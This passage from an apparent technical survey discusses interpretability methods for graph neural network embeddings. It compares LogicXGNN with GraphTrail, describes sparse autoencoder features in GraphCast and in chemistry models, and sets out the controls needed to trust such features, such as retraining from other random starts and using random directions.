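The second step can also discard the information that made a dimension useful. Mean-pooled B is 0.67 for nitrobenzene and 0.78 for benzoic acid, so a threshold of 0.72 separates them. For individual atoms, B is a whole number, so the same threshold means "B is at least 1", which is true of six atoms in each molecule. Only the shapes of those atoms' neighbourhoods can then distinguish the two molecules.

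Geng and colleagues measured how often exactly one class's rule held for a test graph and agreed with the network, giving each class equal weight. Always naming the same class would therefore score 50%. GraphTrail, a method from 2024, also explains a network with logical rules about subgraphs:

| Dataset | LogicXGNN | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN, time | GraphTrail, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 82.7% | 79.8% | 20 s | 42 min |
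| BBBP | 85.3% | 50.0% | 2 min | 94 min |
| Mutagenicity | 81.4% | 65.9% | 10 min | 5.6 h |
| NCI1 | 73.8% | 60.0% | 7 min | 6.7 h |
| IMDB-Binary | 74.2% | 35.4% | 20 s | 18 min |

GraphTrail does badly on BBBP because none of the subgraphs in its explanations is a real chemical fragment, so its rule never applies to a molecule. LogicXGNN takes the subgraphs in its explanations from the dataset, so they are all real.

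BAMultiShapes is an artificial dataset whose classification rule is known. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains two of three motifs: a house, a wheel and a grid. LogicXGNN recovered this rule in full with a tree of depth 10.

It also finished within 3.4 hours on each of three large collections of social networks, where GraphTrail did not finish within its 12-hour limit. It scored 87.4% on Reddit threads, 65.0% on GitHub users and 59.7% on Twitch users, and the last is not far above chance. A neighbourhood whose shape never occurred in training matches no predicate. Such neighbourhoods are rare in molecules but probably common in social networks, where few users have the same pattern of connections around them.

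When Geng and colleagues retrained the network, about two thirds of the explanation subgraphs for Mutagenicity and 60% of those for BBBP recurred. For GraphTrail, 38% recurred for Mutagenicity and 20% for BBBP.

### Weighted combinations and sparse autoencoders

All of these methods compare single dimensions with thresholds, so rotating the embedding would ruin them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead looks for directions, which can point anywhere. It describes each embedding as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In the version that MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, apply to a GNN, the formulas are

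$$\alpha = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\alpha + b$$

Here $v$ is a node's embedding, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\hat v$ is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to 0. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $\alpha$ is the feature's strength at that node. Training makes $\hat v$ as close to $v$ as possible. DINE also rewrites embeddings with an autoencoder. Its training loss favours groups of nodes, whereas an SAE only limits how many features can be active at once.

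This limit is enough to undo the 45-degree rotation of A and B. In the coordinates A′ and B′, the nitro nitrogen is at (0.71, −0.71) and a ring carbon is at (0.71, 0.71). With $k = 1$, an SAE can reconstruct both atoms exactly if its two features point in these directions, which are those of A and B. Using A′ and B′ as features would leave an error at both atoms, since each atom would need both features. With $k = 2$, any two independent directions would give a perfect reconstruction, so training would not favor A and B over other pairs.

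An SAE can also have more features than the embedding has dimensions, so it can handle superposition. In the earlier one-dimensional example, $h = f_1 - f_2$, an SAE with the directions +1 and −1 and $k = 1$ recovers both features unless they occur together.

### A cyclone feature in GraphCast

GraphCast is a weather model from Google DeepMind that forecasts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. Its core is a GNN with 16 message-passing layers on a mesh that covers the globe with 40,962 nodes, each with a 512-dimensional embedding. Every layer adds its output to the previous embedding and applies no activation function to the sum, so there is little reason to expect features to line up with single dimensions.

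MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast on weather data from 1979 to 2019 and trained SAEs on the embeddings from the eighth layer. Their main SAE has 4,096 features, and 32 can be active at a node. Some features follow the time of day in deserts, in rainforests or over the oceans, and one follows the band of heavy rain near the equator. Others are active at particular nodes of the mesh whatever the weather, so they reflect the network's design.

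Two features rise and fall with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other variables. But the features would similarly match anything else with the same yearly cycle, such as polar temperature. A harder test would be to subtract the average cycle and check whether the features still track the ice in years with unusually much or little of it.

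A probe on the best single SAE feature detected tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, measured against storms that people had marked on weather maps. The best single dimension scored 0.01, which the paper calls essentially random. That score is low partly because only about one node in 10,000 is inside a cyclone. Tossing a coin would score 0.0002, and a dimension that flagged 90% of cyclone nodes and 1.8% of all other nodes would be a fairly good detector but still score only 0.01. SAE features are zero at most nodes, so they produce fewer of these false alarms. Choosing the best threshold for each dimension on separate data would make the comparison fairer.

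The advantage was much smaller for atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain. The best single dimension reached 0.30, and only one of the SAEs scored lower. For blocking, in which a weather system stays in place for days, no feature scored above 0.1.

The strongest evidence for the cyclone feature comes from changing it during a forecast. MacMillan and Ouellette started GraphCast as Hurricane Ida was intensifying in August 2021 and forecast ten days in 40 steps. At each step they multiplied the feature's strength by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and left the rest of the embedding unchanged, including the part that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Larger factors produced a stronger storm, with higher winds and lower pressure, and smaller factors a weaker one. Except at a factor of 1.5, which made it impossibly strong, the storm kept roughly to its original path and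 died out over land. With moderate changes, the winds also stayed in balance with the pressure around the eye.

So the feature affects the storms that GraphCast predicts, which a correlation could not show. The physical balance is harder to interpret because, as MacMillan and Ouellette note, the later layers may correct any change to the eighth. Moving the embedding equally far in random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to this feature.

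### Rare chemical groups

Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, compared single dimensions with SAE features in a chemistry language model, which reads molecules as strings of text and is not a GNN. They trained an SAE with 6,144 features on the model's 768-dimensional embeddings of 5 million molecules. The best single dimension detected nitrate groups with an F1 score of 0.056, and the best feature detected them with a score of 1.000.

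Only 0.1% of the molecules contain a nitrate, so the warning about rare events applies here too. A sample of 10,000 molecules would have about ten nitrates, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds. The features also had eight times as many chances to match as the single dimensions did. The fairest comparison would be with a linear probe trained to detect nitrates from all 768 dimensions, since a feature is also a weighted combination of dimensions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their work needs stronger baselines.

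Their toxicity experiment shows that features can also make a model much shorter to describe. Models trained on features and on dimensions predicted damage to mitochondria equally well, but only 19 of the 6,144 features were significant predictors, compared with 213 of the 768 dimensions.

### What training contributed

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) is the most careful study of what probes and SAEs can show about a graph network. It examines SynFlowNet, which designs molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known reactions. SynFlowNet uses a graph transformer with 256-dimensional pooled embeddings and was rewarded in training for drug-likeness, a score calculated from simple molecular properties.

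Linear probes predicted most of 11 molecular properties well. But when A S and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, no probe's R² fell by more than 0.036. For drug-likeness, the property that the training rewarded, R² was 0.586 with the trained weights and 0.581 with the random ones. Only the trained network designs good molecules, so training clearly had an effect, but the probes can't detect it.

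They then trained an SAE with 1,024 features, with an average of 64 active per molecule. To interpret a feature, they compared the 30 molecules that activated it most with 30 that did not activate it. Separate features responded to fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. Another responded to boron, which was present in 90% of its top molecules but only 0.3% of the collection. One feature responded to the absence of a benzene ring.

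The comparison left out molecules with middling values, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem. It also does not show where the features came from. Each atom's type is an input to the network, so an SAE trained on the untrained network might well find the same halogen detectors. A S and colleagues name this test as the obvious next control.

They also set one feature at a time to zero, reconstructed the embedding and applied the probes again. In the clearest cases, probe performance dropped 8 to 23 times as much for the property tied to that feature as it did on average for the others. The features therefore separate information that the probes use, but the experiment doesn't show that SynFlowNet uses it to design molecules. Testing that would require generating new molecules with the feature removed, which isn't possible because the trained weights no longer exist.

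### Features that change between runs

A S and colleagues retrained the SAE on the same embeddings from other random starts, and most features did not reappear. When they matched each feature with the most similar direction in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.237, compared with 0.214 for sets of random directions. Only 2.7% of the features (about 28 of 1,024) had a match above 0.5, and about ten had one above 0.7.

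The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depend on its own training run as well as on the network's. A label such as "feature 758 detects carbonyl groups" therefore applies to one run of one SAE, and someone who repeats the training will probably find something else at number 758. Single dimensions don't have this problem, because dimension 50 of a frozen network stays the same however often someone analyses it.

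Comparing directions may understate how much the features agree, since two features can point in different directions and still respond to nearly the same molecules. Correlating the features' strengths on a shared set of graphs would test this. Until someone does, it is safest to interpret only the features that recur.

### Random features that look meaningful

A sparse feature can look meaningful even if its direction is random. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on embeddings of satellite images, which do not come from GNNs. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 1,024 features in the usual way, and one whose decoder weights $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ stayed at their random starting values while the encoder was trained.

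Benson and colleagues counted how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each feature was aligned with. In one set of embeddings, a typical original dimension was aligned with 12 groups, while 88% of the SAE features were aligned with at most one. Features with random directions were just as selective. Training the directions improved only reconstruction, reducing the unexplained variance to an eighth. They also cite similar results for language models, in which random directions nearly match trained ones on common measures of interpretability.

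Sparsity alone can reduce the number of concepts a feature matches. With 16 of 1,024 features active per pixel, a typical feature is active on 1.6% of pixels. Suppose such a feature is active only on cropland, and cropland covers 10% of the land. The feature is then active on 16% of cropland pixels, which gives an AUC of 0.58. The study required 0.65 for alignment, so even this perfectly selective feature would count as matching nothing. Most features in the study matched nothing, and a feature that matches no known concept isn't easier to understand than one that matches 12.

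For GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an SAE on a copy of the network with random weights. The features it found there also had daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data have them. By eye, the trained network's strongest features looked more like weather patterns, while the random copy's mostly marked regions of the globe. Scoring the random copy's features against the cyclone maps would test this impression quantitatively.

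### Getting back to one dimension

Knowing what an SAE's features represent still leaves open what any particular dimension of the embedding responds to. As with DINE, the decoder approximates each original dimension by a weighted sum of the new features, and the sum is interpretable only if just a few weights are large. For A′, the sum is 0.71 times feature A plus 0.71 times feature B. For a dimension of GraphCast, the sum includes 4,096 features, of which up to 32 contribute at any one node.

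The approximation also needs to be checked for the dimension being studied. An SAE that explains 95% of the variance of the whole embedding may explain much less of the variance of a dimension that varies little, because errors in that dimension barely affect the training loss.

Activation rules also fail to show what a single dimension responds to, but for a different reason. Dimension 6 may belong to five rules with five different translations, and none of those translations applies to dimension 6 alone.

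### When a combination is worth the cost

Comparing a probe trained on the best single dimension with one trained on the whole embedding shows whether a property requires a combination of dimensions. If the single dimension does worse, you can add whichever dimension improves the probe most, and repeat until it performs as well as the whole embedding. If three or four dimensions are enough, their weights are a usable description of how the embedding represents the property. This takes minutes, but you have to choose the property first.

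Activation rules don't need a named property, and they suit networks with few dimensions, a final ReLU and two classes to explain. With only 20 dimensions per layer, the search took three minutes on BA2 and 59 hours on DD. Each extra dimension doubles the number of possible sets, so an embedding with 128 dimensions would need a search that skips most of them. DISCERN adds less than a minute per rule. Its result can depend on the measure used, so it is worth running with at least two measures.

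LogicXGNN is the better choice for someone who wants to know how a network classifies molecules and doesn't mind which dimensions are involved. It is fast, and its subgraphs come from real data. It is of little use for an embedding without a prediction task, because it uses the network's decisions to choose the dimensions.

An SAE makes sense when the axes are arbitrary, nobody knows what to look for, and there are plenty of embeddings to train on. SynFlowNet's SAE used about 32,000 embeddings, while GraphCast's data came to 2.4 billion. Training the SAE is often less work than checking the result, which requires a second SAE from another random start, one with random directions, and one trained on embeddings from an untrained copy of the network. If a feature passes these checks, changing its strength and observing the output, as with Hurricane Ida, shows whether the network uses it.
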